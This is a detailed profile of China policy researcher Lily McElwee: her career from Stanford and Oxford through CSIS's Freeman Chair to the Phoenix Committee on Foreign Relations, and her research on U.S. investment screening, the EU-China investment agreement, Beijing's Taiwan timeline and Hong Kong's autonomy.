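# Lily McElwee: Career and Work on China Policy

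## Who is Lily McElwee, and what posts has she held?

Lily McElwee is an American researcher who studies China's foreign policy and U.S. and European economic relations with China. She runs the Phoenix Committee on Foreign Relations (PCFR), an organisation in Arizona that hosts ambassadors and other speakers and publishes short briefs on world affairs. Before that she was deputy director and fellow in the Freeman Chair in China Studies, the China programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign policy research institute in Washington.

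"Freeman Chair" is the name of both the programme and the post of the scholar who heads it. McElwee never held the post. Jude Blanchette, her co-author on several reports, held it in her time. The Lowy Institute's *Jude Blanchette*, a short biography, confirms this and lists him as now working at RAND, another American research organisation. The chair has since gone to Edgard Kagan, a former U.S. ambassador to Malaysia, whose arrival CSIS (2026) announced on April 13, 2026.

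According to CSIS's *Freeman Chair in China Studies*, Houghton "Buck" Freeman founded the programme in 1994, though the Kagan announcement puts its start in the late 1990s. Its staff study how China's leaders make policy and how the party governs. They also run Interpret: China, which translates and analyses Chinese primary sources.

### Stanford, Citigroup and Oxford

McElwee has a BA with honors in political science from Stanford University. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Lily McElwee* also lists a minor in modern languages (Chinese and German). Her biographies don't give the year of her degree, but she must have earned it before October 2016, when she began her first course at Oxford.

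McElwee very likely worked in finance before graduate school. A doctoral student whose page is on the University of Oxford's website worked in Citigroup's Global Markets division, mainly on Asian and emerging-market equities, and lived in Shanghai from 2005 to 2010. The stored text of the page shows no name, but the student had the same degrees as McElwee, a Stanford BA and an Oxford MSc on the internet, and the same thesis subject, U.S. political debate over Chinese high-tech investment. Both also belonged to Merton College. The student's supervisor, Paul Irwin Crookes, is named in a library catalogue's entry for McElwee's doctoral thesis, *Shifting gatekeeping* (2021). No second source confirms the Citigroup job. Her later biographies omit it, and at most mention that she has lived in China.

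According to the Oxford Internet Institute, McElwee studied there for an MSc in the social science of the internet from October 2016 to September 2017. Her interests there included partisan uses of big data and social media, digital diplomacy, and cross-border high-tech investment, the last of which became the subject of her doctorate.

That doctorate is a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, in China studies. McElwee's biographies omit the year, but the university's archive record for her thesis has a copyright date of 2021 and a deposit date of December 13, 2021. Oxford may have conferred the degree somewhat later, since the record covers only the thesis. Merton College supported the research with its Gerry Grimstone Award and a graduate research grant, and the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies also gave a grant.

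The period covered by her project narrowed as she worked on it. It is 2007 to 2017 on the student page, but 2012 to 2017 in her *Author profile* on E-IR, an international relations website where she reviewed a former Huawei executive's memoir in February 2019. The final title also has the shorter period, so the student page is probably older than the E-IR profile and dates from 2017 or 2018.

### The German fellowship

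In 2021 McElwee became the DZ Bank fellow on transatlantic business and finance at the American Council on Germany, a nonprofit that has worked on German-American relations since 1952. According to the council, academics, journalists and practitioners from either country use this research award to study a question about the transatlantic economy and write a report. McElwee's report was about German reactions to the EU-China Comprehensive Agreement on Investment (CAI), which the two sides agreed in principle in December 2020 and the European Parliament froze five months later.

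The American Council on Germany has given two different years for McElwee's fellowship. It called her its 2021 fellow on the page for a talk she gave in March 2023, but lists her as a 2022 fellow in *Research Completed by Fellows*, a collection of final reports.

The earlier year is better supported. The American Council on Germany's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists nine awards for 2022: five McCloy fellowships, two Duisberg and two Kellen. In the same report, the Council's president mentions research trips by nine fellows, so an accidental omission looks unlikely. The collection of final reports also labels Michael Schwann a 2022 DZ Bank fellow, and the annual report doesn't list Schwann either. The collection's label probably gives the year in which a fellow handed in the final report.

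### From fellow to deputy director at CSIS

McElwee most likely joined CSIS in late 2021 or in 2022, though no source gives the month. The earliest evidence of her there is her biography for the 2022-2023 U.S.-Korea NextGen Scholars programme, which CSIS ran with the University of Southern California. It lists her as a fellow in the Freeman Chair. The text must date from 2022, because another scholar's entry treats an event of February 2022 as past and a job starting in January 2023 as still to come. Her E-IR profile from around February 2019 lists her as a doctoral candidate with no CSIS post, and she deposited her thesis in December 2021, which makes an earlier start less likely.

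In that first job, she worked on global governance, EU-China relations and transatlantic cooperation on China. She also helped with the CSIS-Chumir Global Dialogue, a series of high-level talks on strategic competition and the future of world order.

She was still a fellow in the spring of 2023. The American Council on Germany (2023) used that title in its biography for her talk of March 29, as did the contributor's note to a 2023 journal article by McElwee. Organisers often reuse old biographies, but somebody evidently revised this one between the two uses without changing the job title, because the Council describes her German fellowship as current and the journal note describes it as finished. She was therefore most likely promoted to deputy director after March 2023, and no later than mid-January 2025, when she had already left.

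She remained a fellow while she was deputy director, and her biographies list both titles. According to her biography on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, her research in that period covered China's foreign policy towards the United States, Europe and the Global South. CSIS adds that she co-led Interpret: China and a joint project with the Brookings Institution on U.S.-China cooperation.

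Alongside this work she was a Strategy and Policy Fellow of the Smith Richardson Foundation, which supported her book on how the United States screens Chinese investment. The fellowship is also a research grant, so it involved no change of employer. The University at Albany's notice for applicants, *Smith Richardson Foundation*, lists at least three planned awards of $60,000 each for the round that closed in June 2026, for young scholars and policy thinkers working on foreign policy, security and related history. McElwee's own award may have been larger or smaller. According to Lawfare, she held it while she was deputy director, so she must have won it before the middle of January 2025.

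McElwee also served on the Quad Task Force on China's Strategic Futures, named for the grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and ORF America, the U.S. affiliate of an Indian think tank, organised the task force. CSIS describes her as a member, while PCFR lists the task force among her fellowships. "Member" is probably more accurate. Neither organisation gives dates.

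### The move to Phoenix

By January 15, 2025, McElwee had become president of PCFR and an adjunct fellow at CSIS, according to the author's note on a CSIS brief of that date. An adjunct fellow contributes to an institute's work without being on its staff. PCFR calls the same position "non-resident fellow."

No public announcement gives the date of the appointment, but the best guess is the last months of 2024. CSIS lists work by McElwee steadily from May 2024 to October 7, when it published a report she wrote with Blanchette, and then nothing until the January brief. This is weak evidence, since CSIS published another report by her, with Jon Alterman, in December 2025, long after she had left. Blanchette, the programme's head, seems to have left at about the same time as McElwee, his deputy. CSIS released a podcast episode with him titled "The Exit Interview" on November 12, 2024.

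In her new job, McElwee is president and chief executive of the Phoenix Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee's *Our Team* page lists two other staff members, a director of operations and a program coordinator. Caroline Lynch, a former lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee, chairs the board. McElwee's stated interest in this role is subnational diplomacy, the direct dealings of states and cities with foreign countries, and particularly Arizona's part in it.

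In 2026, McElwee wrote in *The PCFR Dispatch*, published by the Phoenix Committee on Foreign Relations (PCFR), about what Germany's economic changes mean for Arizona (July 30), Taiwan's plan to open a representative office in Phoenix (August 13), and a trip to Dublin with the Arizona-Ireland Trade Commission (October 12). That autumn, PCFR also held a breakfast with Azerbaijan's ambassador and an event on sport with a British consul general. China is now one of several subjects she works on, although journalists still consult her about it. CSIS lists an April 9, 2025 CNN article on Trump's tariffs among her press appearances.

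The table gives each date as narrowly as the evidence permits.

| Post or award | Dates | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| BA, Stanford University | Before October 2016 | Oxford Internet Institute |
| Citigroup, Global Markets division | Before October 2016 | University of Oxford, page without a name |
| MSc, University of Oxford | October 2016 to September 2017 | Oxford Internet Institute |
| DPhil, University of Oxford | Thesis 2021, deposited December 13, 2021 | McElwee |
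| DZ Bank fellow | 2021 (2022 in one listing) | American Council on Germany |
| Fellow, Freeman Chair | From 2022 at the latest | CSIS |
| U.S.-Korea NextGen scholar | 2022-2023 | CSIS |
| Deputy director and fellow, Freeman Chair | Began after March 2023, ended by January 15, 2025 | Lawfare |
| Smith Richardson fellow | Overlapped with the deputy directorship | Lawfare |
| President and chief executive, PCFR | From January 15, 2025 at the latest | Phoenix Committee on Foreign Relations |
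| Adjunct fellow, CSIS | From January 15, 2025 at the latest | CSIS |

### Why the profiles disagree

McElwee's online biographies list different jobs. E-IR still describes her as a doctoral candidate, and Lawfare still describes her as deputy director at CSIS. Both descriptions were once accurate but are now out of date, since websites tend to print an author's biography as it stands when she writes for them, and few update it later.

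The CSIS profile is harder to interpret because its parts were updated at different times. McElwee's job title is correct and the list of publications runs to December 2025, but the biography still describes her as "currently writing" her book and omits PCFR, the organisation she leads in Phoenix. The biography's statement that she "co-leads" two CSIS projects may also be out of date.

Lily McElwee is president and chief executive of the Phoenix Committee on Foreign Relations (PCFR) and a non-resident fellow at CSIS, according to both PCFR and Small Wars Journal, an online magazine on conflict and security. Judging by how each profile describes her book, *Raising the Drawbridge*, Small Wars Journal's is the most current. CSIS's profile describes her as writing the book, and PCFR's staff page lists it as forthcoming. Small Wars Journal's *Lily McElwee* gives a publisher and year, Palgrave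 Macmillan, 2026, as does the excerpt PCFR posted on June 3, 2026.

The better evidence for McElwee's education comes from Oxford, which dates the MSc course and holds her thesis. Her Stanford degree appears in her Oxford Internet Institute profile and in biographies from 2022 onwards. The biographies repeat nearly the same sentence about the degree, while the profile words it differently and adds her minor. McElwee presumably supplied the information for all of them, but nothing in the record contradicts it.

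## What does her research on Chinese investment argue?

McElwee's research on Chinese investment is about how governments that once welcomed closer economic ties with China became wary of them. Her thesis and book are about Chinese companies buying American ones. A shorter study covers Germany's reaction to the CAI, the EU-China agreement that would have given European companies firmer rights to invest in China. In all three, she concentrates on domestic political debate.

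### How the United States screens foreign investment

Investment screening is a government's review of foreign purchases and stakes in domestic companies for risks to national security. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of nine senior officials under the Treasury Secretary, conducts these reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), companies notify the committee of most deals voluntarily. They have good reason to, because CFIUS can rarely reopen a deal it has cleared but can investigate an unreported one at any time, even years after the sale.

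A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation of up to 45 more can follow. The committee can clear the deal, negotiate conditions known as mitigation measures, or recommend that the president block it. The president then has 15 days to decide. From 2016 to 2025, CFIUS handled 2,263 full notices, and only nine ended in a presidential decision. Companies withdrew 536 notices during investigations, though many later filed again.

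The committee dates from 1975. Congress put its review process into law in 1988, when Japanese firms were buying American defence suppliers, and strengthened it in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy the commercial operations of six U.S. ports. The next big change, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), became law on August 13, 2018, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*.

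Before FIRRMA, CFIUS reviewed deals that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. The new law extended its reviews to some smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to some property deals, such as land purchases near military bases. For example, the committee can now review a deal that gives a Chinese fund a minority stake and a board seat in an American chip start-up.

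One of the best-known Chinese cases came a year before the law. Canyon Bridge, a private equity fund with Chinese government backing, agreed to buy the Oregon chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion. The companies notified CFIUS in December 2016 and refiled twice, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Trade Alert* (2017). Lattice Semiconductor (2017) said the companies and CFIUS could not agree on mitigation measures, so CFIUS sent the case to the president. Trump blocked the sale on September 13, 2017. The White House cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role, the security of the chip supply chain and the U.S. government's own use of Lattice products.

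This was only the fourth time a president had blocked a deal on these grounds, the lawyers Gershberg and Schenck pointed out in *President Trump Blocks Chinese Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor Corporation* (2017). All four buyers had Chinese owners or backers, and three of the four orders came between 2012 and 2017, the years McElwee chose for her thesis. But Canyon Bridge wanted the whole company, so CFIUS could stop it with the powers it had before FIRRMA, which mainly extended them to buyers who wanted less than control.

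### The thesis and the Huawei review

In her thesis, McElwee studies "gatekeeping," her term for the debate over Chinese investment and the resulting policy. She looks at "strategic asset-seeking" acquisitions, in which one company buys another to get something it lacks, typically technology, brands or expertise. She starts from the observation that both the volume of attempted acquisitions and the American response to them changed enormously in six years.

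She contrasts this approach with that of earlier scholars, who mostly asked why Chinese acquisitions are controversial. *The Political Economy of Inward FDI Flows*, by Tingley, Xu and colleagues, for example, examines political opposition to Chinese mergers and acquisitions in the United States. McElwee asks about change over time, which a fixed feature of a deal can't explain. Even if state-owned buyers alarm Congress, for instance, their state ownership alone doesn't explain why they alarmed it more in 2017 than in 2012.

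The committee's figures suggest that she chose the right years. CFIUS investigated 79 of 172 notices in 2016 (46%) and 172 of 237 in 2017 (73%), and withdrawals during investigations rose from 21 to 70. So screening had become much tougher before FIRRMA passed. However, the figures cover investors from every country and count refiled deals more than once, and they don't show whether officials had become stricter or deals had become riskier.

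The industry she studied changed along with the years. The early University of Oxford profile, probably hers, covers high-tech investment in general and lists computational methods among its keywords. Her E-IR profile narrows the subject to information and communication technology, and the final title doesn't mention an industry.

In 2019 McElwee also published a review of *Huidu: Inside Huawei*, a memoir by William Plummer. Plummer had run external affairs for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and wrote about the American argument from the perspective of a company at its centre. The book is "highly opinionated but useful," according to the summary printed with the review.

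### *Raising the Drawbridge*

*Raising the Drawbridge* (McElwee, 2026) examines why the United States passed FIRRMA. Chinese investment in the country began to increase rapidly soon after the 2008 financial crisis, and the Obama administration welcomed it as a help to the recovery. Within a decade, Congress had rewritten the foreign investment rules with China in mind. To explain the change, McElwee interviewed administration officials and congressional staff, as well as lawyers, lobbyists and labour activists who took part in it.

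Two chapters trace the history back to the 1970s, and others cover American business and the passage of FIRRMA. Chapter 4 covers American perceptions of China. In a passage that her Phoenix organisation has published, *Reversed Expectations* describes Barack Obama's arrival in Hangzhou in 2016. Chinese officials had approved the Americans' own rolling stairs for Air Force One, then insisted on a Chinese set. They also refused the White House's request for a driver who spoke English, and agreed only when the plane was about to land. By then the Americans had given up on stairs, and Obama left through an exit in the belly of the aircraft. On the tarmac, a Chinese official stopped Susan Rice, the national security adviser, from getting closer to the president.

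Rice said of the day, "They did things that weren't anticipated." McElwee argues that many in Washington were starting to feel the same about China's behaviour in general. She lists its territorial claims in the region, cyberattacks on military contractors and Silicon Valley firms, tighter censorship, and the crackdown on activists and civil society groups. U.S. policymakers had expected decades of trade, diplomacy and cultural exchange to produce a different China.

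The airport scene is a good illustration of a turning point but weak evidence for one. Obama said that friction over security and press access had been a constant of his trips to China and was only "a little more" visible this time. The list of Chinese actions is much stronger evidence.

A harder problem is that Americans came to distrust China in the same years that Chinese firms were trying to buy more of the companies US policymakers cared about. A surge in bids for chipmakers might have produced a tougher law even if nobody's view of China had changed. McElwee's interviews are probably the best way to separate the two explanations, since congressional staff can say what worried their bosses at the time. But people who helped pass a law may remember the reasons for it as clearer than they were.

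The publisher's description calls FIRRMA "aimed squarely at China." That is a fair description of the law's politics but not its text, which doesn't single out specific countries, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) noted. In another report, *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, the service's analysts traced the law to worries about "Chinese and other foreign investment" in advanced technology. In practice, CFIUS also reviews many investors from friendly countries. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but when CFIUS counted each deal only once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked highest.

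### Germany and the CAI

McElwee wrote about a similar loss of enthusiasm in Germany in *The Rise and Demise of the EU-China Investment Agreement*, a CSIS brief from her German fellowship. CSIS probably published it by late March 2023. The text refers to 2023 as the present, and the American Council on Germany's notice for her March 29 talk that year closely follows the brief's wording.

Negotiations on the CAI began in January 2014 and took 35 meetings over seven years. The agreement would have replaced the separate investment treaties that most EU countries have with China. When talks began, China accounted for only 2.1% of the EU's foreign direct investment. Progress was slow until late 2020, when Xi Jinping stepped in with concessions. He wanted a deal before Joe Biden took office, because Biden was keener than Donald Trump to work with allies on China. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor,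 pushed it through in the last days of Germany's EU presidency.

China's promises on market access mostly confirmed openings it had already made, although a treaty would have made them harder to reverse. European businesses preferred the rules on fair competition, under which China agreed to ban forced technology transfer, disclose subsidies in services, and make state-owned companies act commercially. China promised only "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify two international conventions against forced labour. An annex kept China's restrictions on foreign nonprofits, including a right to require that their senior executives be Chinese citizens.

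In March 2021 the EU sanctioned Chinese individuals and entities over the persecution of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Beijing retaliated against 10 people and four organisations in the EU. Two months later the European Parliament suspended ratification of the EU-China investment agreement for as long as the Chinese sanctions lasted.

McElwee interviewed people in politics, business and civil society to find out what Germans thought of the deal, and read the public statements of parties and industry associations. No major party rejected the CAI outright. The Greens and the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business liberal party, opposed ratifying it as it stood. Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian allies (CSU) supported it, and their coalition partners, the Social Democrats (SPD), went along with it. McElwee also cites how often each party mentioned China in its manifesto for the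 2021 election.

| Party | Mentions of China | Reaction to the CAI |
|---|---|---|
| FDP | 22 | Against the agreed text, with 12 formal demands |
| Greens | 16 | Against the agreed text, with no formal list of demands |
| CDU/CSU | 7 | In favour, with some individual critics |
| SPD | 4 | No formal position and no organised opposition |

The Greens and the FDP objected most to the weak promise on forced labour. They also disliked the timing, which gave Beijing a diplomatic success just as a friendlier U.S. government was taking office. On the other side, the CDU's Katja Leikert called it "naïve" to expect an investment agreement to change China's system. But the parties were also divided internally. Norbert Röttgen, a leading CDU politician, warned that the deal would implicitly accept forced labour, while Jürgen Trittin of the Greens saw no problem with the timing.

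The manifesto counts show how much each party wanted to talk about China, but not what it thought. The SPD is the clearest case, with the fewest mentions even though its members of parliament had published a paper in June 2020 calling for a tougher line. The counts also don't adjust for the length of each manifesto, and parties in government have more reason than the opposition to keep quiet about a difficult partner. Still, the counts match the parties' statements on the CAI, which are better evidence.

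Interviews can reveal motives that people wouldn't state in public documents. One interviewee told McElwee that the FDP's demands included calls for other trade agreements, which reassured the party's strongest free-traders. The same person linked the party's scepticism to its voters in small and medium-sized companies, who feared Chinese competition at home. However, many of her interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't judge how typical they were. The interviews also took place after the deal had failed, so some interviewees may have remembered having more doubts than they did in 2020.

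German industry associations thought the CAI had little substance, even though some European governments suspected that it mainly served Volkswagen and other German manufacturers. "In the end, it was only speed," said Wolfgang Niedermark of the BDI, the main industry federation. The associations still supported ratification as a first step, but they didn't lobby against the freeze. This is good evidence that they saw little to lose, because they lobby when a policy matters to them. Companies could keep investing in China without the agreement.

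German nonprofits had hardly followed the negotiations, and the annex surprised them. According to Bertram Lang, a researcher at Goethe University, some foundations read it as if they would have to appoint a Chinese executive the next day.

In the CSIS brief, McElwee argues that China's own behaviour, not American pressure, was souring German opinion of the country. She expects large companies with business in China to keep arguing for engagement. She also finds wide support among German businesses for defensive tools, including stronger European investment screening. She was studying the history of American investment screening at the time.

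The first of these is the most important for U.S. policy, and the evidence for it is good but not conclusive. When China announced in April 2022 that it would ratify the forced-labour conventions, few European politicians were impressed, because what they saw in Xinjiang hadn't changed. But the Chinese sanctions were not the only reason criticism of the CAI grew in early 2021, because the EU published the text and the market-access commitments within weeks of them. Washington also played some part. Jake Sullivan, Biden's incoming national security adviser, publicly asked for "early consultations" with Europe eight days before the deal, and the Greens and the FDP cited the change of government in Washington as a reason to wait. German views of China therefore depended partly on who was U.S. president, though that isn't the same as giving in to pressure.

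Because she sees change as slow and uneven, she advises the Biden administration to work with Europe in small steps and hold more regular talks about China, both between governments and through Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials. She also warns that American economic policy can hinder this cooperation. The Inflation Reduction Act (Biden's 2022 climate and subsidy law) and new export controls on China had both angered European governments, partly because they hurt European companies and partly because Washington had reportedly consulted its allies too little beforehand.

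## What did she write at the Freeman Chair, and with whom?

McElwee wrote mostly with colleagues at the Freeman Chair, most often Jude Blanchette. CSIS lists seven items by her with named authors from May 2024 to December 2025, and Blanchette is named on five. Ryan Hass and Ryan McElveen, her partners in the joint project with Brookings, are on three. Scott Kennedy, who holds the CSIS chair in Chinese business and economics, is on two, a report on Hong Kong and a July 2024 blog post in which seven analysts reacted to the Third Plenum, a Communist Party meeting on economic policy. Jon Alterman, who holds the CSIS chair in global security, is on one, and he and McElwee had also written a report together in April 2024.

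The Hong Kong report contains joint findings and advice, so it is good evidence of what McElwee thinks. Her later volumes with Blanchette and Alterman collect essays by other scholars, so they are better evidence of the questions that interested her than of her answers. She also wrote for academic journals, including *International Affairs* and, in 2023, the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs*.

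### Interpret: China and the Taiwan timeline

The Interpret: China project translated assessments of U.S. policy by Chinese foreign policy scholars for the feature *Chinese Perceptions of America's Indo-Pacific Strategy*. According to CSIS, McElwee then discussed them with her CSIS colleague Ivan Kanapathy, Rosemary Foot of Oxford and Chris Preble of the Atlantic Council. The translations let readers who don't know Chinese check the analysts' interpretations against the text. But scholars in China don't speak for the government, and they can't publish everything they think about its policies.

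The project's study of Taiwan used official documents instead. CSIS's *What is Beijing's Timeline for "Reunification" with Taiwan?*, which credits McElwee and Briana Boland, responded to a growing number of American officials and analysts who believed that Xi Jinping was speeding up preparations to take the island. They cited classified intelligence, more Chinese flights near Taiwan, and the Chinese military's 2027 modernisation target. The study examines the narrower question of whether China's leaders have ever set a public deadline.

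To find out, the researchers reviewed the Communist Party's most authoritative statements on the subject since 2012, and comparable statements from as far back as 1992. These included reports to party congresses, government white papers, leaders' speeches and official accounts of Xi's meetings with Taiwanese representatives.

The closest thing to a deadline that they found is indirect. China's leaders want to achieve "national rejuvenation," the revival of the country's wealth, power and standing, by 2049, the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic. They also describe unification with Taiwan as essential to that goal, which implies unification by 2049, when Xi would be 96. He could therefore try to unify with Taiwan while in power without having promised to.

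Even this deadline is less definite in Chinese than in English in one of the main texts, a speech Xi gave in November 2012. In the English version, Xi gives 2049 as the date for building a modern socialist country and adds that the dream of rejuvenation "will then be realized," but the Chinese sentence about rejuvenation has no "then" and no date.

Xi has also said twice, in 2013 and 2019, that the dispute can't pass from one generation to the next. This is less urgent than it sounds, because he first said it to a former vice president of Taiwan when relations were fairly good, and the phrase doesn't appear in the government's 2022 white paper on Taiwan. One of his predecessors, Jiang Zemin, had already said in 2002 that the question must not "drag on indefinitely." This comparison with earlier leaders is the most useful part of the study, because without it Xi's words would seem newly urgent.

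The researchers accept that Beijing might say one thing and plan another. They argue that public statements still matter because lower-level Chinese officials take their instructions from them. That is a good reason to read the documents, but a government planning an attack would be unlikely to announce the date. The study is strong evidence that Xi has not publicly committed to an early deadline, but much weaker evidence about his plans. The researchers don't rule out a near-term attack.

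### *The Erosion of Hong Kong's Autonomy since 2020*

Hong Kong is a good reason not to rely on Beijing's published dates. In 1984 China promised Britain that the city would keep a "high degree of autonomy" for 50 years after the 1997 handover. *The Erosion of Hong Kong's Autonomy since 2020* (May 7, 2024), by Kennedy, McElwee and Blanchette, examines how much of that autonomy was left after 27 years and what the United States should do.

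Kennedy and Blanchette spent nine days in Hong Kong in September 2023 and held 35 interviews with officials, legislators, executives, academics, journalists and others. McElwee did not go with them. The team also consulted Hong Kongers abroad and U.S. policymakers. The U.S. State Department funded the work.

Kennedy and his co-authors measure autonomy by how far life in Hong Kong differs from life on the mainland and by how much power people in the city have to keep or change those differences. A city could score well on the first measure and badly on the second if it had its own courts and currency only for as long as Beijing allowed them.

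The authors find that the greatest loss was political. After the mass protests of 2019, Beijing bypassed the city's legislature and imposed a national security law in June 2020. The law defined crimes such as subversion and collusion with foreign forces so vaguely that almost any public dissent could qualify. New election rules then required officials to vet every candidate for loyalty.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
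|---|---|---|
| Directly elected seats in the legislature | 35 of 70 | 20 of 90 (from 2021) |
| Directly elected district council seats | 452 of 479 | 88 of 470 (from 2023) |
| Turnout in legislative elections | 58% (2016) | 30.2% (2021) |
| Turnout in district elections | 71% (2019) | 27.5% (2023) |
| World press freedom rank | 58th (2013) | 140th (2023) |

By February 23, 2024, the authorities had arrested 291 people on suspicion of endangering national security and charged 174 of them. A month later the legislature passed another security law by 89 votes to none. Amnesty International estimated that more than 100 civil society groups had closed or left since 2020.

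The courts had changed less. Foreign judges still sat on the highest court, which had overturned the conviction of a journalist who was investigating attacks on protesters. Another judge had refused the government's request to ban "Glory to Hong Kong," a protest anthem, from online platforms. But the Court of Appeal granted the ban on May 8, 2024, the day after CSIS published the report.

Business was also freer in Hong Kong than on the mainland. Money still moved easily in and out of the city, and its currency was still pegged to the U.S. dollar. But in 2022 mainland companies with regional headquarters there outnumbered American ones for the first time in at least 30 years. Fewer than a third of the U.S. companies surveyed at the end of 2023 planned to expand their investment in the city over the next two years.

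The political evidence is the strongest, since anyone can read the laws and count the seats. The economic evidence is harder to interpret. Hong Kong officials blamed the pandemic and U.S.-China tensions for the city's troubles, and both surely contributed. The interviews probably understate the change, because people living under a vague security law have good reason to be careful with visitors from Washington. Kennedy and Blanchette noticed that officials avoided criticising Beijing's economic policies and seldom offered their own estimates of China's growth, though they used to.

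The authors then consider three policies. One, "penalization," would punish those responsible and was the closest to what Washington was already doing. The United States had sanctioned officials including John Lee, the city's chief executive, and withdrawn Hong Kong's special status under U.S. law. The authors worry that more sanctions would push local officials closer to Beijing.

Under "resignation," Washington would treat Hong Kong as just another Chinese city, removing the remaining exemptions in U.S. law one by one and opposing the city's separate membership in bodies such as the World Trade Organization. This policy fits Hong Kong's current direction, but the authors call it a "feel good" strategy. They expect it to speed up the city's loss of autonomy while doing little harm to Beijing, because Hong Kong's economy is now small compared with China's.

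They recommend "strategic engagement" instead. The United States would hold more official talks and Track 2 dialogues with Hong Kong, restore Fulbright academic exchanges, and build ties between universities, businesses and civil society groups. Supporters of the government, its critics and exiles would all take part. Washington would keep sanctions for particular cases and offer immigration and asylum routes to people who want to leave. McElwee gave broadly similar advice on Europe, recommending frequent contact and small steps, with modest expectations.

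The authors' own findings are the best argument against this advice. They conclude that Beijing alone decides how much autonomy Hong Kong has, and that this autonomy will probably keep declining while Xi leads the party. Scholarships and seminars won't change that, but the authors answer that engagement only has to preserve some of what is left, and that punishment or withdrawal would destroy it faster. This is convincing for inexpensive measures such as the Fulbright exchanges. It is less convincing as a case for using sanctions sparingly, because the authors offer little evidence of how earlier sanctions affected decisions in Beijing or Hong Kong.

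### *Defining Success*

The Hong Kong report has the modest goal of slowing a decline. In *Defining Success: Does the United States Need an "End State" for Its China Policy?* (October 7, 2024), Blanchette and McElwee discuss the goal of China policy as a whole. An end state is the final condition a policy aims to bring about, such as a China that accepts the existing international order or one that the Communist Party no longer rules.

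The CSIS website lists the two as authors, but the title page lists them as editors. More than 20 specialists contributed, with funding from the Open Society Foundations. Not all of them were American. According to CSIS, one speaker at the launch was Manoj Kewalramani of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre. The contributors disagree with one another, so none of their answers can be taken as McElwee's own.

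In *The Necessity of a Phased China Strategy*, his chapter of the volume, Cooper (2024) explains how the question arose. For decades the United States hoped for an end state in which China would be more like the West and a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system. Under Xi, it became clear that this wasn't happening. Kurt Campbell, later Biden's deputy secretary of state, proposed replacing end states with "steady states," meaning stable coexistence with no final outcome in view. The Biden administration invested at home, worked with allies and competed with China, reasoning that Washington had little influence over China's future and should concentrate on what it could control.

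Those who want a stated goal have several replies. Cooper makes the political argument that Americans won't make great sacrifices for a competition that never ends. He points out that Joe Biden and Kamala Harris both promised to "win" the competition with China, whatever their advisers wrote in policy documents. Their promises are good evidence of what politicians think voters like to hear, but not of what sacrifices voters would make.

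In *Concrete Goals and Strategic Bargaining with China* (2024), Susan Shirk, who was responsible for China at the State Department from 1997 to 2000, focuses more on how the policy works. She argues that nobody can tell whether "strategic competition" is succeeding, because nobody has said what success would be. She also argues that the policy gives Beijing no reason to behave better, because if American tariffs and technology controls have no stated limit, Chinese leaders will expect more of them whatever they do.

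Other institutions have made the same case. *Charting the End State for US Strategy Toward China* (2025), a set of essays from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, adds that a strategy without a goal could become reactive or lead to escalation.

Agreeing on the goal is much harder. Cooper rejects a return to the old hope of convergence, since China has moved the other way. He also doubts that concessions, for instance over Taiwan, would satisfy Beijing, and sees little support for them in Washington. Bringing down the Communist Party might be beyond American power, and a successor government could be just as hostile. Even Donald Trump's first administration said its policies did not depend on changing how China is governed.

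Cooper's solution is to divide the strategy into phases. While Xi is in power, possibly for another 10 to 20 years, the United States would build up its strength and alliances to show that aggression won't be worthwhile. After Xi, it could hope for a more cooperative leadership or political change from within. Cooper takes this from George Kennan, the American diplomat who expected Soviet power to mellow or break up because of its own failings. American leaders could talk openly about the party's possible failure without trying to cause it.

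This might well attract both parties, but partly because it postpones the choice between them. For the next decade or two, Cooper's policy would look much like Biden's. "Mellowing or breakup" covers two very different outcomes, so it does little to help officials decide what to do now.

Shirk would set smaller goals. She thinks Americans must live with Communist Party rule for the foreseeable future, so Washington should ask Beijing for particular actions and offer something in return. If China let the Red Cross or a similar body confirm that the camps in Xinjiang had closed and that work there was voluntary, the United States would lift its sanctions on the region. If China stopped intimidating its neighbours, Washington would relax some technology controls. American officials would ask for an end to specific subsidies, such as tax rebates for exporters, instead of complaining about Chinese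 "overcapacity" in general.

Her best recent example is the war in Ukraine. Biden warned Xi that military aid to Russia would bring severe sanctions, and Shirk credits the warning with keeping China from sending lethal weapons. But China later helped Russia rebuild its arms industry, and American diplomacy failed to stop it. Shirk concludes that both threats and promises need to be larger. One could equally conclude that clear demands work only when Beijing doesn't care much about the issue.

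Technology is the hardest case for her approach, because China could resume pressure on its neighbours within days, but the United States couldn't take back advanced chips it had already sold. Still, her proposal has an advantage that Cooper's lacks, because Washington would know within a few years whether Beijing had accepted an offer. The Reagan Foundation's *The China End State Question* sets a similar test, requiring any end state to be achievable at reasonable cost, on a realistic timetable and with lasting public support. By that standard, the case for making specific demands is stronger than the case for naming an end state.

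McElwee was also a frequent source for journalists in this period. CSIS lists 35 news items that feature her, including two *Wall Street Journal* articles from the 2024 presidential campaign. The July 31 article was about Kamala Harris's views on China, and the August 29 article was about Xi's efforts to keep relations steady until the vote. On December 13, she appeared in a CNN article about Trump inviting Xi to his inauguration.

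### *Fulcrums of Order*

McElwee's work with Alterman, like her earlier work on the CSIS-Chumir Global Dialogue, is about world order more broadly. In their April 22, 2024, report, *Newcomers Bring New Rules*, they argued that countries need strong multilateral cooperation to deal with complex problems in an era of rivalry, according to CSIS's *Global Order* page.

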